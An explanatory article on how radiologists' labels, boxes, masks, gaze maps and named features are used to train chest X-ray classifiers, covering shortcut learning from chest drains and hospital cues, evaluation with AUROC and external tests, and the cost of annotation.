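# Radiologists' annotations as training supervision for medical imaging AI

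## How medical image classifiers are trained and what experts can add

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan and outputs a probability for each disease on a fixed list. Developers build one by showing a neural network many scans with known diagnoses and adjusting the network until its probabilities match those diagnoses. The known diagnosis is usually just a yes or no for each disease. Radiologists can also draw a rectangle around the abnormality, trace its outline, let a camera record where they look, or name the visual signs that led them to the diagnosis. Researchers have tried using each of these in training.

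Much of this work uses chest X-rays, and pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, will serve as the example throughout. It occurs when air gets between the two layers of the pleura, the membrane that covers the lung and lines the chest wall. According to *Spontaneous Pneumothorax* (Jain, Kandula and colleagues, 2025), the key sign on an X-ray is a visible line, which is the edge of the lung's covering, with a dark space beyond it that lacks the usual lung markings. Skin folds and overlying wires can look like this line.

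Doctors treat many of these patients with a chest drain (or chest tube), a plastic tube that lets the trapped air out. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Review of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Assessment of Lines, Drains, and Airways* that the tip should point towards the top of the lung for a pneumothorax and towards the base for fluid. A drain does not prove a pneumothorax, because doctors also insert drains for other reasons, including fluid, blood, infection and recovery from chest surgery, according to the 2026 review *Contemporary Pleural Drainage in Adult Practice*.

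The running example is an X-ray that shows a pneumothorax in the upper left lung and a chest drain. It is similar to an illustration in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022).

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar et al., 2019) resized each image to 320 by 320 pixels, or 102,400 numbers, and fed it to DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network that passes small filters over the image and combines their responses into larger patterns. The network produced 14 probabilities, one for each label, such as pneumothorax, fracture or enlarged heart. If a patient had both a front and a side view, *CheXpert* used the higher probability for each label.

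The network's weights, several million adjustable numbers, determine what it computes. A loss function, usually cross-entropy, measures how wrong the output is. If p is the predicted probability, the loss is −ln(p) when the label is yes and −ln(1 − p) when the label is no. The example X-ray is labeled yes for pneumothorax, so a predicted probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, while 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

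The training software then calculates which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and how steeply the loss would fall. It starts with the raw score, the number that the network converts into a probability. The slope of the loss with respect to this score is p minus the label, here 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so raising the score lowers the loss. The slope approaches zero as p nears 1. The software works back from the output layer by layer, using this slope to calculate the slope for each weight, and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Irvin and colleagues did this in batches of 16 images and went through the training set three times.

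Standard training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation, finds network weights that make the average prediction error on the training set as small as possible. Most labels are "no", so a network can get a fairly low average error by hardly ever predicting disease. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *ChestX-ray8* and made the scarce "yes" labels count more. In a batch with 4 "yes" labels out of 80, each "yes" counts 20 times and each "no" about 1.05 times.

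The loss does not refer to any location in the image. *Learning To Focus* (2026) explains that the network therefore attends to whatever regions correlate with the label, whether or not they make anatomical sense. On the example X-ray, the network could lower the loss by using either the pleural line or the drain.

### Where the labels come from

Networks like these train on hundreds of thousands of labels. Hospitals already hold a written report for each X-ray, and software can extract labels from those reports, so nobody has to label the images one by one.

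To build ChestX-ray8, Wang, Peng and colleagues searched radiology reports from the US National Institutes of Health's hospital for eight diseases. Two text-mining tools found the disease names, and hand-written grammar rules removed mentions that the radiologist had negated or hedged. The dataset contained 108,948 front-view X-rays from 32,717 patients. The team later extended it to 112,120 images and 14 findings and renamed it ChestX-ray14. They tested the labelling method on separate reports that people had annotated. For pneumothorax, 90% of its labels were correct, and it found 82% of the true cases. An older tool with a cruder negation filter also found 82% of the true cases, but only 32% of its pneumothorax labels were correct.

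The CheXpert labeler of 2019 first searches only a report's "Impression", the summary at the end, for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. Finally, it labels a finding positive if any mention is positive, or uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain. One set of uncertainty rules runs before the negative rules, because a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax" contains the word "exclude", which would trigger a negative rule. Applied to Stanford's archive, the labeler labelled 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients, with pneumothorax positive in 17,313 studies of the training set, about 9%. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) notes that the same software also labelled the 377,110 X-rays of another public collection, MIMIC-CXR.

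Large language models have since made it easier to convert reports into labels. Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation in the Era of Large Language Models*, write that this used to require a custom-trained language model for each use, whereas a general model now needs only the reports and a suitable prompt. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes a labeler based on a large language model that covers 76 findings, compared with 13 for a similar earlier one. Image classifiers are still trained on labels that software extracts from reports. *CheXPoT* (2026), for example, trains a DenseNet-121 on such labels, using a Stanford collection of 223,462 image and report pairs.

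This process produces image-level labels, which record whether a finding is present somewhere in the image but not where. In one ChestX-ray8 report, a radiologist described a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung that also showed along the heart border and the diaphragm. The software kept only "Mass" and "Pneumothorax", though even the full sentence would not have given pixel coordinates. Another report in the collection reads "chest tube remains in place, tip in the left apex. no pneumothorax", but its only label is "Infiltration", so the tube is not recorded. CheXpert has a label for support devices, but it covers all types of device together and is positive in 56% of studies.

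Report labels can also be wrong about the image. A radiologist who writes that the heart size is stable may be describing a normal heart or an enlarged one. Irvin and colleagues therefore had radiologists look at 500 studies afresh, and tested their model against the majority vote of five rather than against report labels.

A person has to mark the image to provide locations. Wang, Peng and colleagues had a radiologist draw 1,600 boxes on 983 images, under 1% of the collection, and used them only for testing. Expert time is expensive, and untrained crowd workers could not do the job. The team thought that boxes for the whole collection might be "completely nonviable for the time being".

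### What a radiologist can add

The table sets out the main forms of expert supervision, roughly from least to most information, as they might look for the example X-ray.

| Form | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Image-level label | Pneumothorax: yes | Where it is |
| Bounding box | A rectangle around the top of the left lung | Which pixels inside the rectangle are abnormal |
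| Mask | Every pixel of the trapped air | What about those pixels indicates disease |
| Gaze map | A heat map with long looks at the top of the left lung and shorter ones at the drain and the other lung | Which looks found disease and which ruled it out |
| Named visual features | Absent lung markings: yes | Where they are absent |

Boxes and masks are both region annotations, in which an expert marks where a finding lies. Saab and colleagues place them on one scale with image-level labels. They call this scale spatial specificity, the amount of information about location in the supervision. They start from a perfect mask on an image n pixels wide and spread the positive area outwards by up to n/r pixels in each direction. With r = 1, the positive area covers the whole image, which gives the same information as an image-level label. With r = 10 on a 320-pixel image, every pixel less than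 32 pixels from the abnormality, both horizontally and vertically, counts as positive. With r = n, the mask is unchanged. As r grows, less of the background, including the drain, is labelled positive.

Gaze maps and named features do not fit on that scale. A gaze map can be blurrier than a box, but unlike a box, it records how long the radiologist looked at each part of the image, including parts that turned out to be healthy. Named features give reasons but may not give a location.

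The usual way to train with named features is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the features and then predicts the diagnosis from them alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied this design to knee X-rays, using ten graded features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) used 11 features and a radiologist's table of which diseases produce which features. For example, absent lung markings are strongly associated with pneumothorax and weakly associated with fluid around the lung.

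Their model starts with the probability that a disease produces a feature, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of the disease given the feature. Suppose absent markings appear 5% of the time for no known reason, and a pneumothorax independently produces them 80% of the time (both figures are invented for illustration). A patient with a pneumothorax then shows absent markings with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.81. If 9% of patients have a pneumothorax and no other disease is involved, a patient with absent markings has about a 62% probability of having a pneumothorax. The expert's contribution took fairly little work, because the radiologist supplied the table and lists of phrases, and software then found the features in the reports.

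### Measuring the result

The standard score for a classifier is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. Suppose two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The diseased image scores higher in five of the six diseased-healthy pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

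In 2017, the best network from Wang, Peng and colleagues scored 0.79 for pneumothorax and 0.63 for pneumonia. Giving extra weight to yes labels had raised its score for enlarged hearts from 0.73 to 0.81. Two years later, the CheXpert model scored between 0.85 and 0.97 on the five findings its developers tested, though on different images with better labels. Rafferty and colleagues' 2026 model averaged 0.80 over six labels, compared with 0.68 for a network of the same design that predicted diagnoses directly from images. The model averaged 0.76 when it had to learn the links between diseases and features without the radiologist's table. This is decent evidence that the table helps, but the features and diagnoses came from the same reports, so part of the score may reflect how radiologists word them.

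AUROC depends only on how a network ranks the images, so a network that ranks X-rays by whether they show a chest drain will do well on any test set where drains and pneumothorax go together. Researchers therefore also run an external test, on images from a hospital or dataset that supplied no training data. Scores can be much lower there. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a DenseNet-121 on image-level labels. Its AUROC for fractures was 0.93 on new patients from the same source, but 0.55 and 0.51 on two outside datasets, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

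To see which parts of an image a network relied on, researchers compute a saliency map, a heat map that estimates how much each part affected the prediction. Class activation mapping, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced, is among the simplest. The last filtering layer of the network holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each recording where some visual pattern occurs. The network totals each grid, multiplies the total by a weight for the disease in question, and adds up the results to get the disease's score. The heat map does the same sum one grid cell at a time:

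M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Here f₁ is the first feature map and w₁ is its weight. In a simple example, the grids are 2 by 2 and there are only two patterns. The first, a pleural edge, has the value 4 in the top right cell (X-rays show the patient's left on the viewer's right) and a weight of 0.5. The second, a drainage tube, has the value 2 in the bottom right cell and a weight of 1. All other values are zero. Multiplying each value by its weight gives a heat map with 2 at the top right and 2 at the bottom right. These add up to a pneumothorax score of 4, half of which comes from the tube.

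Real grids are finer, but still much coarser than the image. In ChestX-ray8, the grid was 32 by 32 for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so each cell covered 32 by 32 pixels. Irvin and colleagues used a related method, Grad-CAM, which takes its weights from the slopes of the output score. Researchers disagree about how far such maps can be trusted.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted region matches the expert's. It is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a radiologist's box is 60 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels to one side, they share 4,000 pixels and together cover 8,000, so the IoU is 0.5. Luo and colleagues counted a box as a hit only if its IoU was above 0.5, so this prediction would not count.

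Wang, Peng and colleagues turned their network's heat maps into boxes and compared them with the radiologist's. For pneumothorax, 38% of the boxes met an IoU threshold of 0.1 and 3% met a threshold of 0.5. The coarse grid partly explains these results, since it tends to make boxes too large. Even so, the heat maps seldom showed where the pneumothorax was, although it was one of the diseases that the network classified best in 2017. Luo and colleagues found in 2021 that their own label-trained network also based decisions on regions away from the true signs of disease.

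People who train models on radiologists' annotations hope the models will work reliably on new patients and make predictions that clinicians can check. A network that has learned to recognise the pleural line should still work in a hospital where most patients have their X-ray before anyone inserts a drain. A clinician could check its prediction by looking for the line inside the box the model drew, or by confirming that the lung markings it reported absent are missing. A model could generalise well without giving clinicians a way to check its predictions, or it could draw a convincing box while its score depended on something else.

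## How yes-or-no labels lead models to shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that goes with the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, so it fails when circumstances change. A chest drain is a shortcut for pneumothorax. Doctors usually insert one after somebody has found the trapped air, so a classifier that relies on drains misses the patients who still need a diagnosis. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) mentions a skin cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and a hip fracture classifier that used the scanner model and whether staff had marked the scan urgent.

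### Why training settles on the drain

Suppose a training set has 1,000 X-rays, divided as follows.

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No pneumothorax | 40 | 760 | 800 |

A network that has learned nothing about the images does best by predicting 0.2 for every image, which gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.50. If it learns only to detect drains, its best predictions are 0.8 for images with a drain (160 of 200 are positive) and 0.05 for images without one (40 of 800 are positive). The average loss falls by about half, to 0.26, although the network has learned nothing about lungs.

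Standard training does not in principle favour the drain, because a network that recognised the pleural line in every image could bring the loss close to zero. But the drain is easier to find, and once the network uses it, there is less pressure to learn the line. The slope of the loss, which is the predicted probability minus the label, measures this pressure. At the start, each of the 200 pneumothorax images has a slope of −0.8, for a total of −160. After the network has learned the drain, the 160 treated cases have a slope of −0.2 each and the 40 untreated cases have a slope of −0.95 each. The total is then −70, and more than half of it comes from the untreated cases.

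Those 40 may also be the hardest to read. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) points out that drains are easy to recognise, while radiologists commonly miss small untreated pneumothoraces. The paper also shows how much visibility matters in a network that sorted bone X-rays into normal and abnormal. At a threshold that cleared half of the normal images, the network caught every image with metal implants but only 89% of those with fractures, even though fractures were nearly three times as common in the data and had more accurate labels.

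Shrinking the images probably makes models rely more on shortcuts. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues reduced their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, as was common at the time. They warn that low resolution removes useful signs of disease and can push a network towards other cues.

### Why an ordinary test hides the fault

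Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of the dataset that they kept out of training, so drains and disease appear together about as often in the test images as in the training images.

On a test set with the same counts as the table, a model that detects only drains would appear to perform well. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, is 160/200, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of other patients it clears, is 760/800, or 95%. The AUROC is calculated by comparing every pneumothorax image with every image without pneumothorax. The pneumothorax image scores higher in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of pairs and ties in 23%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875. The best ChestX-ray8 network of 2017 scored 0.79 for pneumothorax.

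Robust AUROC uses only the test images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Here there are 80, from 40 patients with an untreated pneumothorax and 40 with a drain but no pneumothorax. The model scores every patient with a drain above every untreated patient in this subset, so its robust AUROC is 0. It misses every untreated pneumothorax, but these 80 images make up only 8% of the test set, and the model is right about the rest.

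Random guessing would give a robust AUROC of 0.5. If the untreated cases are faint, the score will fall towards 0.5, but faintness alone should not push it lower. A robust AUROC well under 0.5 is therefore good evidence that the model follows the shortcut.

To calculate it, somebody has to know about the shortcut and record which test images contain it. Labels that software extracts from reports seldom include this information. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out more generally that the patient groups on which a model fails often do not match the information developers have.

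### Drains in real datasets

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem when a radiologist reviewed the images that a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14 got wrong. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, which does not quite fit their other figures. If they used the same comparison images throughout, the overall AUROC should be the weighted average of the scores for cases with and without drains, or 0.91. They report 0.87, which would fit if about 60% of the cases had drains. This discrepancy does not affect the gap between the two scores, although they acknowledge that part of the gap may come from untreated cases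 being harder to see.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the experiment with CheXpert as the training data. Two data science students with no medical imaging experience labelled drains until they had found 300 pneumothorax images that showed one. Each test compared 300 pneumothorax images with 300 images that showed neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. With 24,000 training images, the AUROC was 0.85 when all the pneumothoraces had drains and 0.77 when none did. Training on 24,000 images instead of 4,000 raised both scores but narrowed the gap only from 0.10 to 0.08.

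The same networks did worse in an external test on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with an AUROC of 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. The results of an external test would therefore look fairly reassuring if most of its pneumothorax patients had already been treated. Zech and colleagues had warned about this in 2018. Drains accompany pneumothorax in hospitals everywhere, so a model that relies on them may generalise well and still be of little use in an emergency department.

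One commercial classifier, trained to detect 124 findings, including drains, seems to have avoided the problem. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* Its AUROC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for patients without a drain. They suggest that the detailed labels helped. Of the four patient groups they checked, AUROC fell most, to 0.968, among patients who were not upright, and position was the only one of the four characteristics missing from the training labels.

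This counterexample suggests that a model can learn to separate drains from disease if its developers label drains as a separate finding. The evidence is not strong, though, because only 65 of the ordinary pneumothoraces had no drain, the test images came from the same population as the training images, and the vendor funded the study and employed or hosted nine of its eleven authors. Seah and colleagues also note that the classifier may have been resilient simply because it was already so accurate.

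### When the hospital gives away the answer

A shortcut can also be a property of the whole image. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the NIH, Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai and kept the Indiana images for external testing.

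The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH combined, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. It was also lower at each of the first two hospitals separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined score could be higher than both because most pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without came from different hospitals, and the network could rank those pairs by hospital. A rule that ignored the images and scored every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient achieved an AUROC of 0.861.

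To test this explanation, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
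| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was unrelated to the diagnosis, the network did about equally well at familiar hospitals and at Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network did better at familiar hospitals and the gap between them and Indiana widened. The improvement at familiar hospitals is more certain than the widening gap, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and its scores are therefore imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for its lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

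Networks can easily identify where an X-ray comes from. A separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but it could identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 cells in its grid were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. A radiologist could not mark the location of differences that span the whole image, such as differences in contrast.

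The problem remains even when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the inpatients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency patients.

Networks trained at only one of the two hospitals, however, did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained. Mount Sinai's labels were also based on a broader definition of pneumonia, which included cases where the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may therefore come from different definitions of the disease.

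During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers built training sets in which an image's diagnosis could be determined from its source alone. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation in their first dataset. Its 408 images of COVID-19 patients came from a public collection, largely of figures in scientific publications, and its negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the side markers, therefore predicted the disease perfectly. Their second dataset took both its positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain.

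A DenseNet-121 trained on the first dataset lost half of its predictive performance when tested on the second. The researchers were surprised that a network trained on the second dataset also did well on images from that dataset and poorly on the first. The second dataset's images all came from one region of Spain, but the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two sets covered different periods.

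DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so it did not come from patients whose infection left no trace on the X-ray.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that some shortcuts work at new hospitals. A network could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or from back to front, on images from either dataset. If COVID-19 patients differ from other patients in these ways in both datasets, a classifier can use the difference and still pass an external test. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. The exact share is uncertain because they did not measure how much each remaining shortcut contributed.

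### Changing one cue at a time

Editing a single cue in an image while leaving the patient's anatomy unchanged gives more direct evidence of what a network uses than a drop in performance at a new hospital, which can have many causes.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers, which their saliency maps had often highlighted, between an image from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The positive image's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million.

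Pasting any foreign patch into an X-ray could disturb a network, so as a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size between the two images. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. The marker's content therefore mattered, at least for this pair. In a similar test, the researchers moved the shoulders of a patient without COVID-19 to the top of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive images, and the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57.

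Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with a violet pen. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) before and after adding this cue on the patients' skin. They gave the photographs to a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

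| Photographs | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma | Melanomas found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 of 107 | 22 of 23 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 58 of 107 | 23 of 23 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 3 of 107 | 23 of 23 | 0.993 |

Each mole served as its own control, so differences between patients cannot explain the extra false alarms. False alarms more than tripled, but the AUROC fell by only 0.047. The ink raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas, so it pushed many moles over the threshold for a melanoma diagnosis while largely preserving the ranking. The drop in AUROC here reflected little of the harm, even though every test image contained the shortcut. Winkler and colleagues suspected that ink appeared more often around melanomas than around moles in the training set of over 120,000 images, but they did not confirm this.

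Image generators now make X-rays easier to edit. *RoentMod* (2025) combines two existing image-generation models to edit a real chest X-ray from a written prompt. Its results suggest that current classifiers trained on several diseases at once may still use shortcuts.

### Models trained on images and reports

Many newer models learn from whole radiology reports instead of labels. In CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), one network converts an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for a text. Training moves the two lists closer together if the image and text belong together and farther apart if they don't. A user can then check an image for a disease without further training by seeing whether its list is closer to the one for "Chest Pneumothorax" or the one for "Chest No Findings".

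A radiologist's report contains far more information than a yes-or-no label, but training on reports can still reward a model for using a chest tube to identify pneumothorax. Radiologists who describe a treated pneumothorax will often mention the tube as well, so the words "pneumothorax" and "chest tube" will often appear together. An image network that detects tubes will therefore be better at matching images to reports.

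Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, compared six CLIP-based models on pneumothorax patients with and without drains. They used a precision-based score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on patients with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset, so its result is weak evidence that it avoids shortcuts.

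One of the five, MedCLIP, learns from images and reports that need not come from the same patient, matching them by the medical concepts they share. Sourget and colleagues noticed that its probabilities all lay close to 0.5. This was odd, because earlier work had found that networks become overconfident when they learn shortcuts.

In August 2026, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues examined the model's internal values in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They left its image network, a ResNet-50, unchanged and attached 17 linear probes at successive depths. A linear probe is a simple classifier whose only input is the network's internal values at one point, so its predictions indicate what information is available there. They trained the probes on the NIH images to detect pneumothorax.

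The final probe had an AUROC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. This gap of 0.028 is not comparable to the 0.17 gap from 2020, because here each group has its own images without pneumothorax. Within a group, either every image has a drain or none does, so drains cannot help to rank the images. The drain detector from the worked example would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap.

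The stronger sign of a shortcut came from the probes' confidence, measured as how far the predicted probability was from 0.5. Confidence stayed low through the first 13 of the network's 16 blocks, then rose sharply for patients with pneumothorax. Among patients without pneumothorax, it ended higher for those with a drain. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had found that small, localised cues, such as a red square, affect confidence late in a network, while noise spread over the whole image affects it early. Pedersen and colleagues therefore consider the late rise consistent with the network using drains. This evidence is weak because confidence also rose late for pneumothorax patients without drains, and the measure does not show whether the probe was confident that a patient was ill or well.

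The drain labels are also a problem. For images without pneumothorax, another neural network produced them. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found that three showed a drain but were labeled as having none. According to the labels, 46% of the test images without pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 63% of those with it. If these figures were right, a model that detected only drains would have an AUROC of 0.59 on this test set, so even heavy reliance on drains would do little to raise the overall score.

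Together, the probing study and the comparison of six models give good reason to doubt that training on reports protects against shortcuts, although the probing study alone would not establish that MedCLIP relies on drains. Training on reports may even add new shortcuts. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) notes that models that answer questions about medical images can also use cues in the text, so their accuracy on standard tests overstates how much they use the image.

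*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes shortcuts in medical AI as well documented, but their internal mechanism as not yet established. Drains remain a standard test case for research on shortcuts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026) uses the CheXpert images and drain labels derived from the work of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. It breaks an image network's internal values into 12,288 features, keeps the 120 that best separate pneumothorax from other images, and asks a language model which of those are not evidence of the disease. The language model has no access to any drain labels.

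## How radiologists' boxes and masks are made and what they cost

Region annotations can help train a network to use the pleural line instead of the drain, but radiologists usually have to draw them by hand.

### From hospital archive to finished box

For their 2021 study, Luo and colleagues took 34,501 front-view X-rays of 30,561 patients, along with the written reports, from a hospital archive covering 2005 to 2019. Ten radiologists with 4 to 30 years of experience marked nine diseases with boxes, including pneumothorax, pneumonia and fracture, following the same steps for each X-ray.

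1. Two of the ten radiologists received the X-ray and its report.
2. They labelled the diseases that the report mentioned and drew boxes around the lesions, following guidelines that all ten shared.
3. The team accepted the disease labels on which the radiologists and the report agreed.
4. If the two radiologists disagreed about the boxes, a senior colleague from the same pool, with at least 20 years of experience, made the final decision.

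The radiologists saw the images at full size, could zoom in and change the contrast, and used monitors as sharp as those used for clinical work. None of them took part in the later testing of the models. With two readers per image, the protocol required 69,002 readings, not counting any senior review. That is about 6,900 per radiologist if they shared the work equally.

Showing readers the report in effect adds another reader, the radiologist who wrote it, who may have known the patient's symptoms or seen earlier scans. But it also gives them less reason to look for anything the report doesn't mention. If the first radiologist missed a small pneumothorax, it could stay unmarked, and training would then treat it as healthy lung.

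### Public collections with drawn regions

Few research groups can commission this much work, so most use public collections. Two of the best known began as contests. *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the pneumonia boxes that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) used in its 2018 contest. The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) held the other contest, on pneumothorax, with the American College of Radiology (ACR). *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022) presents boxes on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, and *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) presents boxes on X-rays from a hospital in Spain. CheXlocalize adds masks to CheXpert's small validation and test sets.

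| Collection | X-rays | Regions | Who drew them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR | 12,047, of which 2,669 show a pneumothorax | Masks of pneumothorax | Radiologists from SIIM and the Society of Thoracic Radiology |
| RSNA | 30,000 | Boxes around possible pneumonia | 18 radiologists, with three per image for 4,527 images |
| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 | Boxes for 22 findings | 17 radiologists, with three per training image |
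| CheXlocalize | 902 | Masks for ten findings | Two radiologists, plus three others for comparison on the test images |
| PadChest-GR | 4,555 | Boxes for the findings in each report | 14 radiologists, with two per finding |

Only SIIM-ACR has thousands of pneumothorax cases, while VinDr-CXR has 76 and PadChest-GR has 10. The SIIM-ACR images come from the National Institutes of Health, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that most pneumothoraces in images from that source had already been treated with a drain. SIIM-ACR is therefore good for testing whether masks make a network rely less on drains to detect pneumothorax.

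The 18 RSNA radiologists first practised on the same 50 X-rays, marking them without seeing one another's work, then compared results and asked questions. Some had drawn a single box around both lungs, but the organisers wanted one box per lung. Six of the radiologists then marked 5,000 images each. Twelve chest specialists provided two further readings of the 4,527 images that the test set would be drawn from.

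These readers had no reports or clinical details. They marked areas more opaque than their surroundings and rated how likely each was to be pneumonia if the patient had a cough and fever. The VinDr-CXR radiologists also worked without clinical information, and three of them marked each training image independently. For the 3,000 test images, two other, more experienced radiologists then reviewed the three sets of marks and agreed on a final version.

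Radiologists who see only the image cannot copy a mistake from the report, but they lack context they may need to make a diagnosis. VinDr-CXR partly avoids this problem by using boxes only for visible findings, such as pneumothorax or fluid around the lung, and labeling the whole image for diagnoses such as pneumonia and tuberculosis.

The radiologists who annotated PadChest-GR could not adjust the images' contrast, which made it harder to judge tubes and the area behind the heart. Coelho de Castro and colleagues add that the images have a reduced range of greys, which can hide small pneumothoraces. The absence of a box is therefore weaker evidence of healthy lung than it would be if the radiologists had seen full-quality images.

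### Counting clicks

Saab and colleagues estimate the cost of annotation from the number of clicks. Suppose that m images show disease, each has a abnormalities, a click takes c seconds, and outlining one abnormality takes n clicks. An image-level label needs one click per image. A box needs two clicks per abnormality, for opposite corners. The times are then:

- labels: mc seconds
- boxes: 2mca seconds
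- masks: nmca seconds

If each positive image has one abnormality, boxes take mc seconds more than labels and masks take (n − 1)mc seconds more than labels, where m is the number of positive images, c is the number of seconds per click and n is the number of clicks per mask. Saab and colleagues calculate the extra cost for 10,000 positive images, one second per click, 45 clicks per mask and a clinician who earns $100 an hour.

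| | Clicks per image | Hours | Total cost | Extra cost over labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level label | 1 | 2.8 | $278 | none |
| Box | 2 | 5.6 | $556 | $278 |
| Mask | 45 | 125 | $12,500 | $12,222 |

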